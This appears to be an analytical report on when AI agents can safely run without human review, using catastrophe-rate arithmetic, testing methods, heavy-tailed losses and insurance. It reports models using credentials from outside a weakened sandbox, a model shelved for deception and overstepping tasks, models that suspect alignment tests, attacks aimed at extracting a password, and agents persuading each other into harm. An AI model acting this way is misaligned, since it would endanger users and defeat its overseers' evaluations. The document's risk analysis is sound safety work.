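In the Princeton study, the most capable models from each company also broke the fewest rules. Anthropic's newest models show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding and reasoning. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The rate fell by a factor of about 12.6, or slightly more than one nine.

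Other models show that getting better at tasks doesn't guarantee getting safer. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

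The GPT-6.1 case also suggests one reason the two rates might appear to improve together. If developers hold back models that become more capable but less safe, the models they release will tend to improve in both ways. The pattern would then partly reflect which models developers choose to release, and a company couldn't assume that further training would improve both rates.

Developers may also work on each problem separately. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that safety improved because companies trained for it, and that consistency improved little because companies didn't train for it, although the researchers can't confirm this without access to the training methods. If they are right, the rates of ordinary failures and catastrophes will both fall only while developers work on both.

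### From test scenarios to real tasks

As with the benchmark of overeager coding agents, a company can't use the 3.1% as q, because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, likewise describes the improvement as a result from controlled tests. Using a file from outside the sandbox also isn't necessarily irreversible or harmful.

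To get a rate per real task, a company has to multiply the test result by how often similar situations arise and by how often the action then does lasting damage. Suppose the action always does lasting damage and nothing else causes catastrophes. With a 3.1% rate in tests, q is below 5.25 in a million if the situation arises in fewer than one task in 5,900. With a 39% rate, the situation has to arise in fewer than one task in 74,000 to keep q below that level.

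A situation that occurs once in 5,900 tasks should appear about 17 times in the logs of 100,000 tasks, so a company can estimate its frequency without waiting for a disaster. Measuring a 3.1% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,150 test scenarios. But these estimates cover only the situations that someone thought to test, and the test versions have to resemble the real ones.

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems. Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses) from Mythos 5.1. It judged that these actions were aimed at completing the user's task and saw none that were overtly malicious. A rate of 0.01% is 100 in a million, well above the break-even point of 5.25 in a million, but most of the actions may have been repairable. On the other hand, a task may need dozens of completions, and monitoring can miss unwanted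 actions. The catastrophe rate per task could therefore be above or below the break-even point.

### Near misses and targeted tests

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. Developers of self-driving cars already use them. After a safety driver takes over, engineers can analyse whether the car would have crashed. A company could do the same each time a reviewer or a permission limit stops its agent from deleting something important.

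Suppose a company sees ten near misses in 100,000 tasks, and one near miss in 20 would have become a catastrophe. The estimated catastrophe rate is then 5 in a million. Even if the one-in-20 figure is exact, ten events are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.2 in a million. The one-in-20 figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because checking it directly requires catastrophes. Near misses are more useful as an early warning than for estimating the rate, since a sudden increase after a model update would show up within weeks.

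Targeted testing can save much more time. If all catastrophes come from recognisable risky situations that make up one task in 1,000, the company can test only those. The agent then needs to stay below 5,250 harmful actions per million risky tasks, and showing that it does takes about 570 clean tests instead of 570,000. In the general method, called importance sampling, testers use dangerous inputs more often than they occur in real use, then adjust the result to match real use. These tests need a safe environment because they are meant to provoke serious failures.

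The saving disappears if catastrophes can also come from situations that look routine. Ruling those out at the same rate would still take hundreds of thousands of ordinary tasks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) shows how to bound the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. The bound remains valid however often they check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary 95% bound, stopping this way would make errors more likely.

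This method helps testers decide when to stop, but the rule of three still applies. A kind of failure with a probability of 3/n has a 5% chance of never appearing in n tests, so no method can reliably rule it out without further assumptions.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

Extrapolation replaces some of the missing tests with an assumption about how risk changes as events become rarer. In 2025 Jones and colleagues proposed giving each test input a risk score that measures how close the model came to failing, such as the probability it gave to a harmful response. If S is the share of inputs with a score above x, their method assumes that for the highest scores

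log S ≈ a × x + b

where a and b describe a straight line fitted to the test results. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among a much larger number of inputs.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. The method can fail if the line bends, or if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. A better forecasting formula may not fix the second problem, because the common inputs may contain no information about the rare ones.

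Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stood in for real use. They used the small set to forecast the worst results in the large one, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error.

In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a set of 891 usually had at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making a typical error about eight times smaller, and made the worst leaks far less likely. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14.

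Training only for forecast accuracy would be dangerous, because a model can also become more predictable by behaving worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed a safeguard and kept the same split throughout training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by ignoring any training signal that would raise a risk score.

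The approach isn't ready to certify a company's agent. The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, most of the tasks were artificial, and the gain was much smaller on real toxic prompts, where squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. Training also requires a large set of scored inputs, so the approach saves effort mainly when a company needs many forecasts later. It forecasts the worst case, but the break-even formula needs the average rate. Someone would also have to invent a score for how close an agent came to deleting a database, which is harder than reading off the probability of one word.

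Extrapolating from past improvement has a similar weakness. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed bugs. The line implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A trend can suggest that an agent's next version will be safe enough, but confirming this takes as much testing as it would without the trend.

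### Models that suspect a test

Simulation could supply the hundreds of thousands of tasks that a company lacks, but this works only if the agent behaves as it would in real use. Models now often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Pogorelec reports that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

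A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it acts differently. It might be more careful because it expects someone to be watching, or more reckless because it thinks the database is fake. If it is more careful, its test results will be better than its results in real use. A larger sample won't correct this, because even a test of 570,000 tasks would only measure how the agent behaves when it suspects a test.

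If the model suspected a test in 96% of tasks and the company counted only the other 4%, it would have to run about 14 million tasks to collect 570,000 useful ones. Those tasks might also be unusual, since they are the ones that didn't make the model suspicious. Replaying real work in a copied environment should make a test harder to recognise. Records of real use avoid the problem almost entirely, but the model could do real damage while the company collects them.

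### When missing evidence keeps the reviewer

Suppose an agent's true catastrophe rate is one in a million. Under the break-even formula, the agent is already safe enough to run without review, and removing review would save $3.40 a task, because each review costs $5 and prevents $1.60 of losses. If the company lacks evidence of that rate and keeps review until it has seen 570,000 clean tasks, it gives up about $1.9 million in savings, and there is a 43% chance that a catastrophe will happen before then.

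Waiting that long may be a mistake for a company that wants to minimise expected loss. Suppose it knows that the rate is either one in a million or 20 in a million and considers both equally likely. Removing review from the more dangerous agent would cost an extra $11.80 a task. The company should therefore remove review once it is about 78% sure that it has the safer agent, which takes only about 65,000 clean tasks. Real companies can't narrow the rate to two known values like this. If the higher rate were 6 in a million instead of 20, the two agents would also be much harder to tell apart, though a mistake would cost less.

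Containment reduces both the loss and the amount of testing needed. If a sandbox confines or undoes 99% of harmful actions, the break-even rate in the base example rises to 520 in a million, and about 5,800 clean tasks are enough to show that the agent is below it. The company also has to show that the sandbox works, which takes about 300 attempted harmful actions without an escape. A total of roughly 6,100 tests can then replace 570,000, provided that the 300 attempts resemble what the agent would really do.

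## Losses with no clear limit, correlated losses and insurance

The break-even formula needs C, the average loss from an irreversible action, but some losses are so large or uncertain that people call them unbounded. This can mean three things. The loss may have no limit in principle. It may have a limit that nobody knows, as with the cost of destroying records that many other companies rely on. Or the limit may be more than the company could pay, as when a company with $5 million does $100 million of damage to its customers.

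Only a loss with no limit can have an infinite average. C is hard to estimate when the limit is unknown, and it looks smaller to the company than it is when the limit is more than the company can pay.

### When the average loss is infinite

The Pareto distribution is a standard model for losses that are usually modest but occasionally enormous. If x₀ is the smallest loss, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

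(x₀/x)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If the smallest loss is x₀, the average loss is α × x₀/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The table assumes that x₀ is $100,000 and takes everything else from the base example.

| Tail exponent (α) | Median loss | Average loss | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $126,000 | $150,000 | 35 in a million |
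| 2 | $141,000 | $200,000 | 26 in a million |
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | 17.5 in a million |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | 4.8 in a million |
| 1.01 | $199,000 | $10.1 million | 0.52 in a million |
| 1 | $200,000 | Infinite | None |

The median loss hardly changes, so a company that has seen only a few incidents can't tell which row describes its losses. When α is 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. Losses between $100,000 and $1 million then add about $230,000 to the average, losses between $1 million and $10 million add another $230,000, and so on without end.

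If the average loss were infinite, then under the formula the company should keep its reviewer at any catastrophe rate above zero. But a reviewer who misses a fifth of irreversible actions still leaves an infinite expected loss, so under the same formula the company should not use the agent even with a reviewer.

Most real losses have some limit, even if nobody knows it. The limit affects the average loss more when the tail is heavier (smaller α). With α at 1, counting every loss above $1 billion as exactly $1 billion gives an average of $1.02 million, and raising the limit to $1 trillion increases the average only to $1.71 million. With α at 0.5, the same change raises the average from $20 million to $632 million, and the break-even q falls from 260 in a billion to about 8 in a billion.

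Estimating α takes many incidents. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of incidents, so an estimate of 1.1 from 20 incidents is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.6. Showing that α is above 1 would take about 465 incidents, or nearly 90 million tasks at a catastrophe rate of 5.25 in a million.

### Losses the company can't pay

A bankrupt company pays only what it has, and whoever suffered the damage bears the rest. If α is 1.1 and the company has $5 million, it could pay for 98.6% of incidents in full. Yet its average loss per incident is only $424,000, compared with an average total loss of $1.1 million, because so much of that total comes from the few incidents it couldn't pay for in full.

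If the company uses only its own losses as C, its break-even q is 12.4 in a million, compared with 4.8 in a million if C includes all the harm. An agent with a rate of 10 in a million would then work without review, because a reviewer would save the company only $4.19 a task, even though the reviewer would prevent $9.60 of harm per task in total. Better measurement wouldn't change the company's decision, because its arithmetic is already correct. It would need a reason to count the rest of the harm, such as compulsory insurance or a rule that limits what unreviewed agents may do.

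### The argument for a hard limit

Some people argue that when losses could be this large, society should stop comparing averages and set a maximum acceptable probability. The best-known mathematical argument comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that uncertainty about the basic features of a risk makes its tail heavier, even after people have learned from the available data.

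Suppose, for example, that losses follow an exponential distribution, in which very large losses are extremely rare, but nobody knows its average. For an observer with no prior opinion about that average, the predicted distribution of the next loss has a Pareto-like tail whose exponent is the number of losses seen so far. The predicted average is infinite after one loss, but after ten it is only 11% above the average of those ten.

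More data would therefore solve the problem if harm grew in proportion to money lost. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" also assumes a strong aversion to the largest losses, so harm grows without limit as a society comes close to losing everything. If harm grows fast enough, its expected value stays infinite however much data anyone collects, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors argued in their 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle* that a small chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take the risk often enough, and that no later gain can make up for ruin. At a catastrophe rate of 5 in a million per task, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39% over 100,000 tasks and 99.3% over a million. Keeping that chance below 1% over a million tasks would require a rate of about one in 100 million.

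Repeating a task many times doesn't by itself make the expected-loss calculation wrong. If each catastrophe costs $1 million and the company can pay, five of them in a million tasks cost $5 million, which the average already includes. The calculation fails when a single loss would bankrupt the company. Suppose a catastrophe costs $10 million, all the company has, and occurs at a rate of 0.4 per million tasks. A reviewer would save only $4 a task, so a $5 review isn't worth its cost under the formula. But removing the review raises the chance of bankruptcy over a million tasks from about 8% to 33%.

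Taleb and his co-authors reserve their principle for irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, and accept ordinary cost-benefit reasoning for local harm. The principle wouldn't cover one company's bankruptcy, which is local, or most of the agent failures described so far. It might cover a fault that spread through many companies at once.

### Limits in aviation and industry

Engineers already set maximum rates above zero for dangerous failures. The US aviation regulator's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Its guidance allows "hazardous" failures up to once in 10 million hours and "major" ones, which mainly reduce safety margins, up to once in 100,000. Each step up in severity requires failures to be 100 times rarer, which is much like limiting the expected loss.

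The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown valve, SIL 4 allows between one failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000, but that is the lower edge of this range. For equipment in continuous use, SIL 4 allows one to ten dangerous failures per billion hours.

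An automatic check on an agent's commands resembles the shutdown valve, with each dangerous command as a demand. If an agent tries something irreversible and harmful in one task in 1,000, a SIL 4 check would reduce the catastrophe rate to between 0.01 and 0.1 per million tasks. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the planted commands in its August test. Even SIL 1, the least strict level, requires a miss rate below 10%.

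### Arguments against a hard limit

Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010) accepted that the dismal theorem could hold, but only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. The condition on risk aversion is demanding because it implies that a society would give up almost everything to remove even the smallest chance of losing everything. If the worst possible harm has a finite value, the expected harm is finite too.

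The tail can still matter when the worst possible loss is finite. If people value the worst outcome as a loss of $100 trillion and its chance is one in a trillion per task, it adds $100 to the expected loss of every task, far more than the $5 cost of a review. Nobody could check a probability that small, so the decision would depend almost entirely on a guess about it.

Weitzman (2009) replied to earlier criticism from Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. The basic idea is sound even if no average is infinite, because a calculation that depends on an assumed thin tail may still greatly understate the loss.

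A ban on any chance of unlimited loss would also rule out human workers. An employee with access to a company's database can delete it, but companies grant this kind of access because the work is worth the risk. A technician's mistake led to Knight Capital's loss. In 2017, a GitLab engineer accidentally deleted live customer data, and an Amazon employee's mistyped command disrupted a large part of the web for about four hours.

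It therefore makes sense to compare the agent with the people it would replace. Suppose a person charges $50 per task and makes an irreversible mistake in 10 tasks per million, while an agent costs $5 per task and makes one in 20 per million. Ignoring ordinary failures, the agent is better if the average loss from such a mistake, C, is below $4.5 million. If the agent's rate is instead 5 per million, it is both cheaper and safer, so a company can choose it without knowing C, provided that mistakes by the agent and the person are equally severe.

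That condition may not hold. An agent can delete thousands of files before anyone reacts, as Claude Code did in the case described earlier, while a person working by hand might notice the mistake after the first few. The human rate is also usually unknown. Governments count deaths per mile driven, but few companies record how often their staff permanently destroy something. If a company's staff have completed 100,000 such tasks without a catastrophe, the rule of three shows only that their catastrophe rate is probably below 30 in a million.

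Agents may also do far more work than the people they replace. If an agent is half as likely as a person to cause a catastrophe per task, but its low cost leads the company to run ten times as many tasks, the company can expect five times as many catastrophes. The extra tasks might still be worth the added risk, but comparing the agent's error rate with a person's can't justify them, because nobody was doing those tasks before.

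### Tail loss as a middle course

A company that doesn't want to rely on averages alone but finds a fixed maximum probability too blunt can also consider its tail loss, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The table shows the tail loss for a year of 100,000 tasks in the base example, with the agent at the break-even rate of 5.25 in a million.

| Irreversible actions in a year | Without review | With review |
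|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $525,000 | $105,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $2.37 million | $1.11 million |
| Chance of two or more catastrophes | 9.8% | 0.5% |

At this rate, keeping review costs the same on average as removing it, including ordinary failures and the reviewers' pay. But removing review raises the tail loss by about $1.27 million. If the company would pay 10 cents to reduce its tail loss by a dollar, review is worth an extra $1.27 a task and the company should keep it.

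The company has to choose carefully the period over which it measures tail loss. In the worst 5% of single tasks, the average loss is only about $115, because nearly all of those tasks are ordinary failures that cost $10. A $1,000 limit on that average would allow a catastrophe rate almost ten times the break-even rate. Tail loss also doesn't help if the average loss is infinite, because the average of the worst cases is then infinite too.

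### When many companies use the same model

A company with one agent can treat its catastrophes as isolated events, but an insurer or model developer has to consider that thousands of agents might all fail for the same reason.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $10 million, and in most years the actual total is between about $4 million and $16 million. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it costs every company $1 million. The expected total is still $10 million, but the actual total has a 99% chance of being zero and a 1% chance of being $1 billion.

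Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, prove the general result. Let g be the chance of the shared fault, μ₁ the average loss per customer when it occurs, and μ₀ the average when it doesn't. The variance of the average loss across customers has two parts. One comes from chance differences between customers and shrinks towards zero as their number grows. The other comes from whether the fault occurs, and is equal to

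g × (1 − g) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

When customers share a fault, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer doesn't depend on the number of customers. In the example, it is about $99,500 whether there are 1,000 customers or a million. If the losses were independent, it would be about $3,100 with 1,000 customers and about $100 with a million. An insurer with too little money to pay for the shared fault has at least a 1% chance each year of being unable to pay its claims, however many policies it sells.

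Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for tail loss in their second chapter. If tail loss covers the worst 5% of cases, the tail loss per company in the example approaches $1 million × 0.01/0.05, or $200,000, as the number of companies grows. This is 20 times the expected loss of $10,000. If the losses were independent, the tail loss per company would instead fall towards the expected loss.

They also examine agents that can pass a problem on to other agents, for example through shared passwords or tools. If each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average, the problem dies out. If the average is above one, the problem can reach a large part of the network. A large outbreak would reach about 31% of agents at an average of 1.2, and about 80% at an average of 2.

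Dividing the network into isolated parts normally limits the damage, but an agent can also persuade another to do something harmful by sending it a convincing message. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, each affected agent affects, on average, 0.8 others through technical connections and 0.4 through messages. A security team that checked only the technical connections would conclude that problems die out, although the total is 1.2, and problems keep spreading when it is above 1. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the problem in both ways, which may not always be true.

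Using different models might not prevent correlated losses either. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress. Suppose each agent causes $1,000 of harm by itself, plus a share of the average harm caused by the others. The average harm per agent is $1,250 if that share is 20% and $2,500 if it is 60%. If a crisis raises the share from 20% to 60% for every agent at once, the average harm doubles, and adding more agents doesn't average out the increase.

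We don't know whether real agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models took a test originally given to finance professionals. The models followed the crowd against their own information in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. Instructions to maximise profit made the models follow the crowd more. The result depends on whether stress does the same, which no experiment has tested.

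*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. A fault in one provider's model can therefore affect many deployments at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it about a week later. The paper also notes that each provider offers several models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup keeps the service running when a model goes offline, but it doesn't help if the first model has already deleted records.

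Correlation between companies' losses doesn't change the break-even rate for a single company, whose expected loss is the same whether or not others fail at the same time, but it does affect which kind of review is safest for everyone. Suppose a fault makes agents at 1,000 companies attempt the same harmful command. If each company has its own reviewer who catches 60% of such commands, about 400 companies suffer the loss. An automatic check that catches 89% of such commands would allow fewer losses on average. But if all the companies use the same check, it might block this command everywhere or nowhere, leaving an 11% chance that all 1,000 suffer the loss.

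### Pricing losses without a claims history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but few claims have involved AI agents, and the agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years. They caution that the data is noisy and mixes many kinds of incident.

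They also argue that the largest losses are growing. Their examples run from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a solar company's 2025 lawsuit against Google, which alleges that false AI search results cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If average severity rose more than fivefold, the increase would outweigh the 80% fall in frequency.

A rising record loss is weak evidence that typical severity has changed, because more incidents mean more chances for an extreme one. With a tail exponent of 1.1, four times as many incidents would raise the typical record loss about 3.5 times even if nothing else changed. The increase in these examples is far larger, but they are a few selected cases, and some are unproven claims in lawsuits. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from a larger market.

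Xu and colleagues propose setting prices from what an agent does instead of from past claims. Their method reads a trace, which is the record of an agent's actions during a task, and scores each action by how irreversible it is. Reading a file scores 0, editing a file under version control 0.1, sending an email 0.8 and permanent deletion 1. This score multiplies the others, such as how many files or records an action affects, so a fully reversible action adds nothing to the risk. The method then combines the trace with what the customer has at stake to estimate the loss. The premium is

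(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × tail loss

where θ is a margin on the expected loss, λ is a charge for each dollar of tail loss, and the tail loss covers the worst 5% of cases.

In one example, an agent repairs some code and then updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The estimated chance of a loss is about 6% after the code repair and 23% after the database update. The expected loss is $6,453 and the tail loss is $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administrative fee, the premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss.

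The insurer can use the same estimates to decide when to intervene. Under the break-even rule for a single episode, it should require a review, a sandbox or a halt when the intervention would reduce expected claims by at least as much as it costs. Xu and colleagues assume that reviewing coding work costs $80, so a review of the database update would be worthwhile if it prevented just 1.2% of the expected loss.

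In a test on 1,000 real coding traces, the rule triggered intervention in 18.8% of them and reduced the tail loss by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule, which triggered intervention whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool, affected 25.7% of traces but left a higher tail loss of $5,018. Better pricing without intervention left the tail loss unchanged, because a premium only changes who pays for the loss.

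The agents' actions were real, but Xu and colleagues simulated the losses using assumed values for each customer. They also assumed what share of a loss an intervention would prevent. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes, but this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The risk score predicted task failure only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.637. The 72% is best read as evidence that choosing where to intervene can work better than a list of dangerous tools, not as a forecast of how much a company would save.

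Tail losses also make insurance expensive. In a separate simulation with invented customers, premiums covered the insurer's claims and running costs in 23.8% of periods when λ was 0.3. When λ was 1, premiums covered them in 79.8% of periods, but only 51.5% of deployments were still worth insuring without intervention. Choosing the best intervention for each deployment raised the share worth insuring to 67.5%.

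### What insurance changes about review

Insurance can replace one uncertain number in the break-even calculation with a price. If an insurer offers one premium with review and another without it, the difference is what the company would save on insured losses by keeping the reviewer. Removing review saves money when the reviewer costs more than this difference plus the cost of the ordinary failures and uninsured losses that the reviewer would prevent.

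Suppose an insurer covers all irreversible losses in the base example, with θ at 5% and λ at 0.1, and calculates the tail loss over a year. At a catastrophe rate of 5.25 in a million, the annual premium is about $789,000 without review and $221,000 with it, a difference of $5.68 a task. Review also saves 80 cents a task on ordinary failures, so it is worth $6.48 a task, and the company should keep it at $5. The break-even rate falls to about 3.7 in a million because the premium includes a charge for bad years.

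If the premium is the same with or without a reviewer, the company loses this incentive to keep one. Removing the reviewer then costs it only the 80 cents a task from ordinary failures, so it saves a net $4.20 a task however dangerous its agent is. An insurer can prevent this by requiring review for certain actions, or by making the company pay the first part of each loss.

Insurance could also let companies remove reviewers who add little protection. Xu and colleagues argue that companies often keep human approval so that someone is accountable for an expensive mistake. If an insurer will compensate the victims, the company no longer needs a distracted reviewer to provide accountability, and can pay for review only where it prevents enough loss to justify its cost.

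Insurers may be able to measure rare losses better than any one company can. If an insurer covered 1,000 companies that each ran 100,000 tasks a year at the break-even rate, it would see about 525 catastrophes a year. That is enough to estimate the average catastrophe rate to within about 9% and to learn something about the tail. One company would need almost 900 years to do the same. However, customers with different systems would have different rates, and Trout and colleagues note that insurers have often kept such data to themselves.

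Pooled claims records can also help make work safer. In the US in the 1970s, anaesthesia killed about one patient in 10,000. Malpractice insurers began sharing their claims with anaesthetists, who used them to develop safer methods. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted these methods. By the 1990s, the death rate had fallen to about one in 100,000. Trout and colleagues report that experts regard the claims project as a major reason for the fall, though other advances in medicine probably contributed.

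For now, insurance often doesn't fully cover correlated losses or losses with no clear limit. Trout and colleagues report that insurers deal with shared faults mainly by excluding failures of the underlying model and by limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars. They estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI, so a company may not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim. An insurer that considers only the claims it pays also has no financial reason to require a review that prevents losses above the policy limit.

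Governments can cover losses that private insurers won't. For US nuclear accidents, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for losses above that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes, because they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for losses above about $50 billion. Such a scheme would compensate more victims, but a company deciding whether to remove human review would still have to count the harm that money can't repair, such as a patient's death or the release of private medical records.
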